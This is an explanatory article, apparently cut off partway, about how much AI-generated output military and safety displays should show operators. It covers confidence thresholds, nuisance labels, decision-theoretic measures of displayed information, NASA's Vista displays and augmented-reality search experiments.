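# Information overload in AI-driven military displays: how much machine output to show an operator

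## The problem and the terms needed to discuss it

Information overload in a military display occurs when software puts more on the screen than the operator can read, judge and act on in the time available. Radar operators and pilots faced overload before machine learning, but it came from raw signals. Now it comes from software that finds objects in those signals, names them, ranks them and explains the ranking. Each of these outputs takes up screen space and the operator's time. A designer usually decides how much of this output the operator sees, years before the operator uses the display.

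The armed forces still regard information overload as an unsolved problem. In December 2026, Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey of the US Air Force's acquisition office warned that once everything is linked together, "we risk drowning people in the data" unless the services take care (Trevithick, 2026, *Pilots 'Risk Drowning In Data' When Controlling Future CCA Drones*). He was speaking of Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed aircraft that pilots of crewed fighters are meant to direct in flight, perhaps three to eight per fighter.

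A simpler machine shows the structure of the problem better than a fighter cockpit does. The example comes from guidance on human systems integration (fitting a system to the people who operate it), dated April 2024, from the US Defense Department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO). CDAO (2024) announced the guidance that May with three companion guides, which cover testing AI models, testing their integration into larger systems, and operational testing, in which representative users try a system on realistic missions. All four are still on the office's resources page, CDAO's *Testing and Evaluation*.

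A checkpoint scanner's software labels the weapons it is meant to find, but also combs, lip balm and wallets. A label is a box, icon, highlight or text tag that software attaches to an object it has detected. The operator must therefore sort through the labels before acting on any weapons.

Every one of these labels is correct. If the model never again confused a comb with a knife, the operator would still have just as many correct labels to sort. A more sensitive model might add to them by detecting the lip balm it used to overlook. The overload comes from the decision about what to display, which better recognition does not change.

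The guidance divides information quality into objectivity, utility and interpretability. These mean, roughly, that the information is accurate and unbiased, that it serves the user's purpose, and that the user can make sense of it. Utility includes completeness, the degree to which a display contains everything the operator needs for the task. Interpretability includes parsimony, which means limiting the quantity of information shown so that the operator can find and understand what is needed in time. A display can therefore pass on utility but fail on interpretability. If the scanner labels every weapon, for example, its display is accurate and includes everything the operator needs, but the knife is still hard to pick out.

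A display can be both complete and parsimonious, as when a scanner labels all the weapons and nothing else, or neither, as when it labels every comb and misses the knife. The two goals conflict because software cannot perfectly identify which objects matter, so a designer who removes the unimportant ones will eventually remove an important one too.

### From sensor to screen

Suppose a person at the checkpoint carries a folding knife and seven ordinary items. Information about the knife has to pass through several stages before it can affect what the operator does, and at each stage a designer has chosen how much to pass on.

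Before a sensor forms an image, somebody has decided where to point it and what to record. In *Overwatch Imaging's ASO Software Integrates AI with Sensors* (Burgess, 2026), Greg Davis, the chief executive of Overwatch Imaging, says that the US Navy collects far more data than its people can look at, and sometimes does not collect data because it knows that nobody could look at it. Davis sells software that sits between sensor and crew, so he has a commercial interest in this claim. If he is right, operator overload can stop some data from being collected at all, and no operator will notice that it is missing.

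The next step is detection, in which the software searches the image for patterns that match the categories it has learned. The designer chooses these categories. A model with no category for combs will never label an object "comb", and it may be more likely to mislabel a comb as a knife.

For each candidate, the software computes a score, often between 0 and 1, for how strongly the pattern matches the category. The designer decides whether the operator sees these scores and sets the confidence threshold, which is the score a detection must reach before the software shows it. If the knife, lying edge-on to the sensor, scores 0.62 and the comb, flat and unobstructed, scores 0.97, a threshold of 0.5 shows both objects, but a threshold of 0.7 hides the knife.

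Raising the scanner's threshold thins a crowded display by removing uncertain labels, but a label can be certain and still useless, like the one on the comb. The number of mistaken labels the threshold removes for each weapon it hides depends partly on how rare weapons are. To remove the comb's label, the designer needs a rule that shows weapons and hides combs whatever their scores. Such a rule requires the designer to judge in advance what matters at every checkpoint where the scanner will be used. A guard looking for knives doesn't need to see a wallet labeled, but a guard looking for forged papers may.

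Output that passes the threshold and the rule becomes a label. The designer chooses whether to use a hard-edged box or a faint glow, a full name or a symbol, and one tag for each object or one for several. *Flightcrew Alerting* (2010), advice from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to aircraft makers, describes two ways to group alerts. An "umbrella message" replaces several alerts that have a common cause. When an engine shuts down, for example, the crew sees one message about the shutdown instead of separate ones for the generator, the hydraulic pump and the bleed air. A "collector message" replaces related alerts that don't have a common cause, such as when a single "doors" alert covers several open doors. A scanner could likewise use one label for "seven personal items" and a separate label for the knife.

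The operator then looks at what is beneath the label and judges whether the software was right. The designer controls how many labels arrive per minute and whether the operator can still see the plain image. If the labels come too fast, the operator may not be able to check them in practice, even if the procedure requires it. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that critics made this complaint about AI targeting at a hearing in Washington in September 2026. They were giving a warning and had not measured the effect, but the mechanism is clear enough. Finally, the operator decides whether to stop the person or wave them on, and the designer has chosen whether the software recommends one or the other.

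### What can go wrong on the screen, and in the operator

The knife and the comb are enough to separate the errors.

| Object | What the screen shows | Term |
|---|---|---|
| Knife | "Knife" | Correct, relevant label |
| Comb | "Comb" | Irrelevant label |
| Comb | "Knife" | False label |
| Knife | Nothing | Miss |

A false label, or false alarm, does not match its object. An irrelevant label is correct, but its object does not matter to the task. A miss is an object that matters but that the software does not label. A knife labeled "comb" has a false label, though the consequences are those of a miss. Precision is the share of displayed labels that mark something that matters. If the person is carrying eight objects, only one of which matters, and the software labels all eight correctly, precision is one in eight. Engineers who test a detector usually count a correct "comb" as a success,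 so they would give the same screen a precision of 100 percent. A developer can therefore accurately report high precision for a system that its operators find exhausting.

Aviation regulators make nearly the same distinction between false and irrelevant alerts. The FAA defines a false alert as one caused by a failure of the alerting system, and a nuisance alert as one that is inappropriate or unnecessary in the circumstances even though the system is working as designed. The scanner's combs are nuisance alerts. The match is not exact, because the FAA sorts alerts by their cause. A detector in perfect order will still mistake some combs for knives, and it is not clear that the FAA's definition would count this as a "failure". Whether a label is true matters more to an operator deciding what to do about it than whether a component broke.

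Workload is the mental, physical and time demands of current tasks relative to what the person has available. The same eight labels may therefore be trivial at an empty checkpoint and too many when a queue has formed. Clutter is any displayed item that slows or prevents finding others. The comb's label is clutter if it delays finding the knife, and otherwise it is just unnecessary. Counting the items on a screen is therefore a poor way to measure clutter.

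Situational awareness means perceiving what is in the environment, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. An operator could read all eight labels correctly and still not notice that a second person has walked round the scanner. If this happened because the labels held the operator's gaze, it is an example of attentional tunnelling, which means attending to a marked item so closely that unmarked events go unnoticed. One bright box can cause this just as twenty can, so a sparse display is not automatically safe.

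### Three kinds of display

Military software raises the question of quantity in three main settings, and an omission does different damage in each.

The scanner belongs with displays that place labels over a scene. The main military type is aided target recognition, software that detects possible targets in sensor imagery and marks them for a person, typically with coloured boxes on a vehicle's screen or in a soldier's headset. False labels are a known problem with these displays. *Aided target recognition visual design impacts on cognition in simulated augmented reality* (Gardony et al., 2022) describes an experiment with soldiers in which a simulated aid marked the real target and gave each civilian a one-in-three chance of being marked too, partly to reflect the limits of current systems. About ten civilians were in view at a time, so three or four were usually marked wrongly. An unlabelled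 object on such a display is still visible, so an alert operator can find it unaided.

Command-and-control maps show units, vehicles and tracks as symbols, which software increasingly creates by combining data from many sensors. If the software leaves a symbol out, the map shows empty ground and gives the operator no second chance to spot what is missing.

Recommendations with explanations are a step further removed from the evidence. The software proposes a course of action, such as which threat to engage first, and may add reasons, a confidence figure or some alternatives. Transparency means how much a system shows of its goals, reasoning, predictions and uncertainty. Greater transparency gives the operator more information to check the proposal against, but also more to read. *AI, Human Judgment, And Decision Reliability In High‑Tempo Military Operations* (Mackiewicz, 2026) lists fabricated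 outputs, misclassifications and opaque decision processes among the weaknesses that AI brings to command, and adds that stress and compressed timelines make human judgment less reliable too. The weaknesses of AI are a reason to show the operator more, but the effects of stress and time pressure are a reason to keep it short.

### Everything, or very little

One argument for showing everything is that designers set a filter in advance, so they have to guess which objects will matter when an operator uses it. On many displays the operator cannot discover a wrong guess, because an object the software has hidden looks the same as one that is not there. Hiding an object wrongly can also do much more harm than showing one unnecessarily, since an irrelevant label takes only a glance but a hidden weapon may kill people. Nor can a person take real responsibility for a strike if software removed the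 contrary evidence before they saw it. Finally, Gardony and colleagues cite research in radiology and surgery in which conspicuous computer markings drew attention away from other findings or led diagnosticians to stop searching too soon. Operators may therefore be more likely to miss an unmarked object than if they had no software at all.

However, an operator may not notice everything on a screen, and can miss a knife among forty labels. The US rule on cockpit alerts, set out in FAA (2022), requires designers to prevent any alert that is "inappropriate or unnecessary". According to FAA, frequent false and nuisance alerts add to the crew's workload and reduce its confidence in the system, until the crew may ignore a real alert. If the same is true of labels, enough irrelevant ones will eventually cause an operator to miss a weapon, which weakens the argument that showing too much does far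 less harm than showing too little. Cropsey's remarks, reported in Trevithick, also support showing less. The general's model was the telephone, whose workings are enormously complex but whose user simply touches the screen.

Aviation is a weaker precedent than it looks, because the makers of an airliner built it and can therefore list most of the conditions that deserve an alert. Nobody can make such a list for a battlefield, where the enemy tries to look unimportant. Even cockpit alerts cannot be too sparse, because the FAA also requires each one to give the crew what they need to identify the condition and work out the corrective action, if there is one.

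The Defense Department's design standard requires displays both to provide information and to limit it. Astro UXDS's *MIL-STD-1472 Compliance* (2022), an audit of a software design kit for space operations, reproduces the relevant clauses. Displays must provide context, and must not let scrolling or a page break hide critical data. They must also show only the level of detail that an action or decision requires, and make critical items stand out. A designer could follow all of these clauses and still not know whether to add a particular label.

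One compromise is to show little at first and keep the rest, including the combs and wallets, one keystroke away. This preserves completeness in a weaker sense, because the operator can get to everything if they have time to look and some reason to suspect that looking is worthwhile. A filter that has wrongly hidden a weapon gives them no such reason.

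## Theory: when showing more makes a decision worse

Decision theory contains a result that seems to favour showing the operator everything. If looking at evidence uses no time or other resources, an ideal decision-maker can expect to do at least as well by looking before choosing as by not looking. Ramsey (1990) proved this in *Weight or the Value of Knowledge*, a note published sixty years after his death. By then the statisticians L. J. Savage and I. J. Good had published their own proofs. Graves (2022), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, extended Good's argument to uncertain evidence, which is the kind a detector with a confidence score supplies.

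An example with invented figures shows why the result holds. A ship's operator has to decide whether to engage an approaching aircraft or hold fire. Engaging a non-hostile aircraft carries a loss of 100, holding fire against a hostile one carries a loss of 60, and a correct choice carries no loss. Based on the core display (the items always on the screen), the chance that the aircraft is hostile is 0.7. The expected loss is 0.3 × 100 = 30 for engaging and 0.7 × 60 = 42 for holding fire, so the operator should engage.

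Suppose the operator can also open the aircraft's flight plan, which has a one in six chance of lowering the probability to 0.2 and a five in six chance of raising it to 0.8. At 0.8 the operator still engages, with an expected loss of 20, and at 0.2 the operator holds, with an expected loss of 12. The weighted average is about 18.7, so if reading the flight plan takes no time or effort, it reduces the expected loss by about 11.3.

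The operator cannot expect to lose by looking at more information, because engaging as before remains an option. Wheeler's *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too* quotes Savage as writing that "the person is free to ignore the observation." Good added the condition that the cost of collecting and using the evidence must be negligible. On a military display, collecting meets this condition because the data are already in the computer. But an operator has to read an item to use it, and usually has to read at least part of it to find out that it can be ignored.

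Wheeler describes two exceptions unrelated to reading time. In one two-player game, both players receive 2 if neither knows the state of the world. If one learns it and the other knows this, the informed player receives at most 1.5, because the opponent plays differently. Wheeler argues that free information can also hurt a person deciding alone, if they believe a range of probabilities instead of a single figure. Both exceptions could arise in war, but neither is needed to explain why a crowded screen does harm.

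### Putting a price on reading

The standard treatment of reading time comes from work for NASA's Mission Control in Houston. Horvitz and Barry (1995), in *Display of Information for Time-Critical Decision Making*, studied the flight engineers who monitored the Space Shuttle's propulsion systems. If an engine developed a fault while firing, the engineers had to decide quickly whether to let it run, stop it or redirect fuel. Letting it run could destroy the engine or the whole Shuttle, while stopping it too soon could force the crew to ditch in the ocean. An expert estimated how the chance of an explosion grew with each moment of delay, so the time an engineer spent reading could be measured as added risk.

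Horvitz and Barry begin with a measure that leaves this price out. Let $E$ be the items already on the display, $e$ the items that the software might add, and $\mathbf{E}$ everything the software knows. Let $A^*(E)$ be the action that an ideal reader would choose after seeing only $E$. The software then judges this action by the probabilities that all the evidence supports:

$$eu[A] = \sum_j u(A, H_j)\, p(H_j \mid \mathbf{E})$$

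Here $H_j$ stands for each possible state of the world, such as "hostile", and $u$ for the value of taking action $A$ in that state. The expected value of revealed information (EVRI) is the improvement that the extra items bring about:

$$\mathrm{EVRI}(e) = eu[A^*(E+e)] - eu[A^*(E)]$$

If the extra items do not change the action, EVRI is zero, however interesting they are.

Suppose the software has processed the flight plan, and all the evidence together implies a 0.2 chance that the aircraft is hostile. An operator who sees only the core display will engage, at a true expected loss of 0.8 × 100 = 80. An operator who also sees the flight plan will hold, at an expected loss of 0.2 × 60 = 12. The EVRI of the flight plan is therefore 68. If the flight plan had instead raised the probability to 0.8, its EVRI would have been zero. The earlier figure of 11.3, one sixth of 68, is the flight plan's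 value to a designer who must decide years ahead whether to display it. Software that decides at the moment of use can instead use the value for the actual case, 68 or zero.

The net expected value of revealed information (NEVRI) adds the time $t$ that the operator takes to read what is displayed:

$$\mathrm{NEVRI}(e) = eu[A^*(E+e),\, t(E+e)] - eu[A^*(E),\, t(E)]$$

If each added item takes time worth 3 to read, showing the flight plan alone still has a net value of 65. But the software may be unable to pick it out, and may show it along with other items that have no bearing on the decision.

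| Display | Items added | Action | Cost of action | Cost of reading | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core only | 0 | Engage | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| Core and flight plan | 1 | Hold | 12 | 3 | 15 |
| The same, with 21 irrelevant items | 22 | Hold | 12 | 66 | 78 |
| The same, with 22 irrelevant items | 23 | Hold | 12 | 69 | 81 |

The full display is worse than the core display when it shows 22 or more irrelevant items beside the flight plan, even though only the full display includes the one fact that would stop the operator from firing on an aircraft that is probably harmless. This does not contradict Ramsey's theorem, which assumes that evidence takes no time or effort to use, because that assumption no longer holds here.

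The calculation assumes that the operator reads everything before acting. An operator who read the items in random order and stopped at the flight plan would read about half of them on average. The full display would then not become the worse choice until it had 44 irrelevant items. But stopping there is safe only if the operator knows that none of the unread items would reverse the conclusion, and an operator has little reason to be sure of that on an unfamiliar screen.

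It also assumes that every second of delay does the same harm. Horvitz and Seiver, in *Time-Critical Action*, distinguish urgency, where losses mount steadily with delay, from a deadline, where delay does little or no harm until a certain moment and a great deal after it. If the operator has time to read ten items before the aircraft comes within range, nine irrelevant items beside the flight plan do no harm, but a tenth irrelevant item may be disastrous. The operator often does not know when the deadline will fall, so a display that is harmless on one occasion can be far too full on the next.

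### Readers who are not ideal

An ideal reader who sees the flight plan holds fire, but a real one might misread it or trust the core display more. Horvitz and Barry therefore define the expected value of displayed information (EVDI), which replaces the ideal reader's single best action with the probability that this operator will take each possible action $A_i$:

$$\begin{aligned}\mathrm{EVDI}(e) = {} & \sum_i p(A_i \mid E, e) \sum_j u[A_i, H_j, t(E+e)]\, p(H_j \mid \mathbf{E}) \\ & - \sum_i p(A_i \mid E) \sum_j u[A_i, H_j, t(E)]\, p(H_j \mid \mathbf{E})\end{aligned}$$

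Suppose that operators with the core display engage nine times in ten, and that operators who have also read the flight plan still engage four times in ten. The expected loss falls from 73.2 to 39.2, a gain of 34, or 31 after subtracting 3 for the burden of reading. That is less than half the value to an ideal reader. Eleven irrelevant items are now enough to cancel the gain, compared with 22 for an ideal reader. If clutter also makes the operator more likely to misjudge the flight plan, even fewer items would cancel it.

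Later work treats the gap between ideal and actual use in the same way. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) defines a signal's value by how much it could reduce losses if a person used it optimally, and warns that people may misinterpret it or give it the wrong weight. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) measures what a signal could add to the information people's decisions already reflect, without assuming they reason perfectly. This matters for displays because an operator may already know what a label says. A correct label on a tank in plain view adds nothing to the decision but still takes time to read.

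An extra item can mislead even an ideal reader who reads instantly. In a variant of the example, the core display implies a probability of 0.5. The operator holds, since the expected loss is 50 for engaging and 30 for holding. The software then adds that the aircraft has not answered a radio call, which raises the probability to 0.7, and the operator engages. The flight plan, which the software has read but not displayed, would lower it to 0.2. Judged by all the evidence, the radio item moved the operator from an action with an expected loss of 12 to one with an expected loss of 80, so its EVRI is minus 68. Ramsey's theorem still holds, because it concerns the average over all the possible contents of an item, whereas here the software already has the evidence that this particular item is misleading when shown alone.

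*Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making* (Guo and Spiess, 2026) studies this problem with a model in which an algorithm has access to every feature of a case but can show a person only a few. Its main test was a simulation with no human participants, using about 1,500 homes around Minneapolis and St Paul, each with 44 features including its price. Choosing up to ten features to suit each home cut the simulated reader's losses by more than half, compared with showing the same ten for every home. It also did better than showing all 43 features other than the price. The model ignored the time and effort of reading, so this second improvement came entirely from leaving out features that would have misled the reader. Choosing features this well would be harder for a combat system, which rarely has complete information about a case.

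The right selection also depends on whether the reader asks why an item is on the screen. Guo and Spiess call readers naive if they take the displayed items at face value and fill in the rest with a best guess, and sophisticated if they also draw conclusions from what the algorithm left out. A sophisticated operator who sees no flight plan might infer that the software found nothing unusual in it. Guo and Spiess show that a selection designed for sophisticated readers can serve naive ones arbitrarily badly. It can also be impractical to compute, whereas the best selection for naive readers is tractable as long as the number of displayed items has a fixed limit. They therefore recommend designing for the naive reader. This also seems right for military displays because operators under pressure are unlikely to reason about a selection rule that nobody has explained to them.

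Economists reach a more qualified conclusion when they let readers choose what to attend to. *Optimal Attention Management* (Lipnowski, Mathevet and Wei, 2020) models a well-meaning designer who cares only about the quality of the decision and a reader who also minds the effort of thinking. If the world has only two possible states, the designer should always disclose everything. With three or more, the reader has to choose which differences to study and may neglect the important ones, so the designer can do better by withholding something. In the paper's example, a teacher prepares a student for an exam whose answers are "true", "false" or "uncertain". When attention takes fairly little effort, the teacher should present some of the clear-cut questions as uncertain. When it takes more, the teacher should emphasise only one side of the uncertain ones.

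The result for two states appears to conflict with the aircraft example, where the aircraft is either hostile or not, yet the full display did worse. The results differ because the reader in Lipnowski and colleagues' model spends attention only on the information they choose to take in and can ignore the rest without effort, whereas the ship's operator spends attention on every item on the screen. How closely a real display resembles either case depends on how easily an operator can tell, without reading an item, that it is safe to skip.

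### The Vista displays

Mission Control's existing propulsion display was a dense, unchanging page of figures for two large engines and three banks of thrusters. To see trends, engineers had to call up more screens filled with large tables of numbers. The Vista project, which began in 1991, tried to adapt the display to the situation. Horvitz, Ruokangas and colleagues describe its first prototype in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach to the Display of Information for Time-Critical Decisions*. A probabilistic model used telemetry, the sensor readings sent from the Shuttle, to estimate the probability of each fault. When the probability that an engine was normal fell below a set level, the panel for that engine expanded to show more detail.

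The panels kept their relative positions as they grew and shrank, so an engineer always knew where to look for the left engine. A small palette in the corner showed each system as a green button that flashed red if there was a problem. Engineers could click a button to see more or less detail than the software had chosen.

The next version, Vista-II, went into service in 1993. Barry, Horvitz and colleagues explain in *Vista Goes Online* that it showed groups of faults in a compact summary while little was wrong, and switched to the full list when the probability of any fault passed a threshold that the engineer could adjust. It ranked four possible actions: continue the burn, stop it, or switch to one of two backup arrangements. It could also withhold new information. Some faults produce a convincing pattern at first, then begin to resemble a different fault as the readings change. Since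 the first pattern is the best guide to the real problem, engineers could set a second threshold above which the program stopped updating its diagnosis.

These early displays used fault probabilities and preset levels of detail. Horvitz and Barry later added EVRI to a prototype of Vista-III, which used it to colour the most valuable readings so that engineers would look at them first. This use is cautious, because the other readings stay on the screen even if the calculation is wrong. Horvitz and Barry also propose bolder uses, such as finding the smallest set of evidence that would lead an expert to the best action and showing only that. In the aircraft example, this set would be the core display and the flight plan.

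The bolder use has a weakness that is not apparent from the formulas. EVRI is calculated as if the software's view of the evidence were correct, so if that view is wrong, the smallest set is whatever best persuades the operator to agree with a mistake. Horvitz and Barry recognise that models can be incomplete, and want future systems to estimate how reliable their own diagnoses are. They report that experts and trainees were enthusiastic about Vista, which is encouraging but does not show whether the engineers made better decisions.

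### Thresholds and sorting

Most detection software uses only a confidence threshold, which is simpler than EVRI. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a sensor covers 1,000 objects, 10 of which matter. At a low threshold, the software labels 95 percent of the objects that matter and 10 percent of those that do not. At a high threshold, it labels 80 percent and 1 percent, respectively. The operator has 60 seconds, takes 2 seconds to check each label, and always judges correctly.

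| | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Labels on objects that matter | 9.5 | 8 |
| Labels on other objects | 99 | 9.9 |
| All labels | 108.5 | 17.9 |
| Precision | 9% | 45% |
| Targets found in 60 seconds, in random order | 2.6 | 8 |
| Targets found with unlimited time | 9.5 | 8 |

The operator can check 30 labels in 60 seconds. At the high threshold, the operator checks all 18 labels in 36 seconds and finds eight targets. At the low threshold, the operator checks little more than a quarter of the labels and finds about a quarter of the targets. That is a third as many as at the high threshold, even though the software has detected more targets. With unlimited time, the operator finds more targets at the low threshold. The two thresholds yield the same number at about three minutes, so the same threshold may suit an analyst at a desk but not the crew of a vehicle.

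Much of the difference arises because targets are rare. If 100 of the 1,000 objects were targets, about half of the labels at the low threshold would mark targets, and the operator would find about 15 in a minute, compared with 27 at the high threshold. The high threshold would still be better, but by a factor of less than two.

A designer can avoid most of this dilemma by keeping the low threshold and sorting the labels by confidence. The 18 labels that would have passed the high threshold then come first. The operator checks them in 36 seconds, finds the same eight targets, and spends the other 24 seconds on the next dozen labels, which yield about 0.2 of a target on average. An operator with more time can continue down the list toward 9.5 targets. Sorting therefore does slightly better than the high threshold when time is short and as well as the low threshold when there is enough time,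 without anyone having to predict how much time there will be.

Sorting by confidence does nothing about irrelevant labels, though. At the checkpoint, it would put the comb above the knife. A better order takes account of what is at stake. Horvitz and Seiver describe a measure that Vista's designers first developed for this purpose, the expected cost of delayed action (ECDA), which compares the best action now, at time $t_0$, with the best action at a later time $t$:

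$$\mathrm{ECDA} = \max_A \sum_j u(A, H_j, t_0)\, p(H_j \mid E) - \max_A \sum_j u(A, H_j, t)\, p(H_j \mid E)$$

The first Vista prototype listed possible faults twice, once by likelihood and once by likelihood weighted by the loss from delay. The two orders can differ sharply. A fault with a probability of 0.6 and a loss of 5 per minute of delay has a weighted score of 3, while a fault with a probability of 0.1 and a loss of 100 per minute scores 10 and goes first. The comb goes to the bottom of the weighted list whatever its confidence, because nothing is lost by dealing with it late.

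Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues prove a general version of this in *Should I stay or should I show?* (2026). In their model, software can give a person extra information in only a limited share of cases. The best policy gives it in the cases where it most reduces the person's expected error, and stops when the limit is reached or when more information would no longer help. This policy still uses a threshold, but the threshold applies to the expected reduction in error instead of the detector's confidence, and it changes with the limit.

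To estimate this value, Giacchetta and colleagues collect decisions on the same cases from different people, some with the information and some without. They then train a model to predict the errors in each condition and subtract one prediction from the other. If the estimates are poor, the policy can be worse than never showing anything, but only by a limited amount. In two studies, people did at least as well when the learned policy decided when to show them extra information as when they asked for it themselves. The advantage varied with the task, perhaps because people were less inclined to follow advice they had not requested. The method treats each case separately, but on a crowded screen each label makes the others slower to read, so a label worth showing alone may not be worth showing with a hundred others.

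Labels on a headset display are also harder to sort, because they sit on objects in the scene rather than in a list. The designer could make the more valuable labels brighter, much as the Vista-III prototype used colour, but the operator would still be looking through all 108. Sorting also can't help with an object that the software never detected. The arithmetic here assumes how false labels affect an operator's performance, but experiments on labels over a scene have measured that effect.

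### The argument from context

Sorting and thresholds both require somebody to say in advance what makes an item valuable. Woods, Patterson and Roth (2002) argue in *Can We Ever Escape from Data Overload?* that no fixed rule can do this, because the significance of a piece of data depends on its context. They think not knowing beforehand which data will be informative is a harder problem than clutter, which designers could cure by showing fewer items, or lack of time, which automation could ease by taking over some of the work. An earlier version with the same title, written for the US Air Force (Woods, Patterson and Roth, 1998), applies the argument to intelligence analysis.

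Their main example is a computer printout from a radio observatory in Ohio in August 1977. It had 50 columns, one for each radio channel, and every 12 seconds the computer printed one character in each to show how far the signal was above the background. Most of the page was blank or held low numbers, and letters stood for values above nine. An astronomer noticed the sequence 6EQUJ5 in one column and wrote "Wow!" beside it.

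A filter that showed only strong signals would have kept those six characters but removed most of what made them remarkable. The astronomers knew that the signal occupied a narrow band because the neighbouring columns were empty. They knew that it had switched on or off because a steady source would have appeared twice, a few minutes apart, in the telescope's two beams. The empty parts of the page were evidence, but only to someone who knew how the telescope worked and what to look for.

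The usefulness of an alarm also depends on context. Woods and colleagues quote a flight controller who recalled that when lightning struck the Apollo 12 spacecraft and every warning light came on, "the lights were absolutely no help at all." Each light may have been useful on an ordinary day. *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* (Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo, 2025) describes how a hospital monitor can sound its alarm constantly for a marathon runner, whose resting heart rate is below a threshold that suits most patients.

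Suppose that in the aircraft example the flight plan changes the right decision only once in a hundred approaches. Its average benefit is then 0.68, which is less than the penalty of 3 for reading it, so a designer who has to choose one rule for all occasions should leave it out. That rule is correct on average, but in the one approach in a hundred where the plan matters, it leads the operator to fire on an aircraft that has an 80 percent chance of being harmless.

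Woods and colleagues conclude that designers should organise data before selecting from it. They should make the relationships in the data visible and let people find what matters. Jalaeian and colleagues turn this into a rule that displays should "organize—but not reduce—data". They also rank a machine's interventions by the strength of the judgment each one expresses. Filtering ranks above highlighting because it removes data the machine classifies as irrelevant, while highlighting leaves that data on the display. Their rules draw on 120 articles and feedback from practitioners, and they say the rules still need testing in use.

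This argument is decisive against a fixed confidence threshold or a fixed list of categories. It may not defeat Horvitz and Barry's approach, in which an item's value depends on all the other information the software has. The flight plan was worth 68 in one situation and nothing in another. But software can account for context only where its model includes it, and Vista worked in unusually favourable conditions. According to Barry and colleagues, engineers knew in advance every possible fault in the engines they monitored and the valid responses to any combination of those faults. As with cockpit alerts, no such list exists for a battlefield.

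Even when everything is organised, the operator still has to pass over the irrelevant items. Twenty-three well-arranged items are therefore better than the core display only if skipping an irrelevant item takes less than the 3 that reading it would. Woods and colleagues show that skilled people can pass over irrelevant items in a familiar layout, since the astronomer picked out six characters on a page of them. But he had no time limit, and they add that this takes great expertise and that even then people often miss significant data. Experiments in which software declutters tactical maps bear directly on this disagreement.

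### The missing numbers

The theory gives a way to calculate the right amount to show, but the calculation needs figures such as the operator's reading time. In the threshold example, the high threshold is better for an operator who needs 2 seconds to read each label. If half a second were enough, the operator could check all 108 labels within the minute, and the low threshold would be better. The choice changes at about two thirds of a second per label. Horvitz and Barry left it to future research in psychology to measure how much delay and confusion clutter causes, and how much a layout that keeps changing hinders an operator.

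A second gap is the user model, which gives EVDI the probability that the operator will take each action. The Vista team asked expert trainers to remove from the full diagnostic model the distinctions that a trainee would not yet understand. The trainers were comfortable doing this, but it took so much work that Horvitz and Barry expected EVDI to be more useful for training than for live operations, where only experts made the decisions. They also had no firm basis for predicting what a trainee with given beliefs would do. Giacchetta and colleagues use records of real decisions instead of trainers' judgment, but armed forces have few such records from combat, and people may behave differently in exercises.

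The costs are the hardest figures to obtain. Vista's came from surveys of all the flight controllers who monitored these engine firings, and Barry and colleagues describe the figures as the controllers' "gut feeling" about the right response. The controllers had the same job and the same spacecraft to protect. A ship's captain, a military lawyer and a passenger on the approaching aircraft would not agree on what a wrong engagement costs relative to a wrong decision to hold fire, and their disagreement would affect what the display should show. If wrongly holding fire costs 200 instead of 60, the value of the flight plan falls from 68 to 40. If it costs more than 400, engaging is the better choice even when the chance that the aircraft is hostile is only 0.2. The flight plan then has no value because it cannot change the decision, and software that followed the measure would not display it.

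## Experiments: labels placed over a scene

In the threshold example, a false label is assumed to take two seconds of the operator's time and do no other harm. Some experiments suggest that false labels do more harm than this, because people who saw them overlooked correctly labeled targets.

In most of these experiments, the researchers chose which objects to mark instead of running real detection software. The experiments can therefore show how people respond to good and bad labels, but not how often a fielded system will produce bad ones.

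### What a correct label is worth

A person searching a crowded scene without help often has to check the objects one by one. Warden, Wickens and colleagues (2023), in *Fast, Accurate, But Sometimes Too-Compelling Support*, use a standard model of this kind of search, in which the average search time is

$$ST = a + \frac{nT}{2}$$

Here $n$ is the number of non-target objects, $T$ is the time to reject each one, and $a$ is the time to confirm the target and respond. The model divides by two because a searcher reaches the target halfway through, on average. A label that is always right cuts the time to $a + T$ because it leaves only one object to check.

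The same group had tested such a label a year earlier. In *Visual Search in Augmented Reality* (2022), Warden, Wickens and colleagues had 24 people search a room for one of 32 objects built from toy blocks. The participants wore a HoloLens 2, a Microsoft headset that draws images over the wearer's view. An arrow pointing to the target cut their average search time from 10.2 seconds to 4.9 seconds and their error rate from 19 percent to 7 percent. The group later estimated $T$ at 0.29 seconds and $a$ at 4.6, so people with the arrow spent nearly all their time making sure they had the right object.

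An aid in the middle of the view saves the wearer from looking away, but it also covers part of the scene. Warden and colleagues tested this trade-off by showing each aid either in the centre or about 15 degrees lower. People were faster on average with the aid in the centre, at 6.5 seconds compared with 7.3. Centring a small picture of the target saved the most time, about 2.2 seconds. Centring a map of all 32 objects, with the target highlighted, saved none, apparently because the map hid enough of the room to cancel the time saved in eye movements. People were still faster with the map, at 6.7 seconds, than with no aid, because it showed them where to look. Every aid in this experiment was correct, and the target was always in the room.

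Labels save more time in harder scenes. Graybeal, Gerrity and colleagues (2024), in *Spatial Accuracy Requirements for Visual Search Cues*, gave 29 US soldiers a simulated thermal camera and up to 60 seconds to find one armed person in an arc of unarmed people. At the longest range, an exact label cut search time from 30 seconds to 16 when people stood 20 metres apart, and from 49 seconds to 21 when they stood half a metre apart.

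The label helped even when it was misplaced. In some trials, the researchers moved it up to 5 degrees away from the armed person, which often left it closer to somebody else. At the longest range, a label 5 degrees off saved 12.9 seconds compared with no label, and soldiers found the target in 94.5 percent of trials instead of 71 percent. A label 1 degree off saved 18.1 seconds. But each scene had only one label, and it always referred to the real target, so the soldiers never had to decide which of several labels to trust.

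### False labels and missing labels

In *Reliability requirements for augmented reality in visual search tasks*, a study partly funded by the US Army, Monfort, Graybeal and colleagues (2018) tested what happens when some labels are wrong. They asked 83 students and 57 online workers to click on every tank in a series of still pictures of grassland. A simulated aid placed a tank icon above each object it identified as a tank. The aid's only errors were missing some tanks for one group and labelling some houses as tanks for the other. It was right 25, 40, 55, 70, 85 or 100 percent of the time, with nine pictures at each level. Everyone began with nine pictures that had no icons, for comparison.

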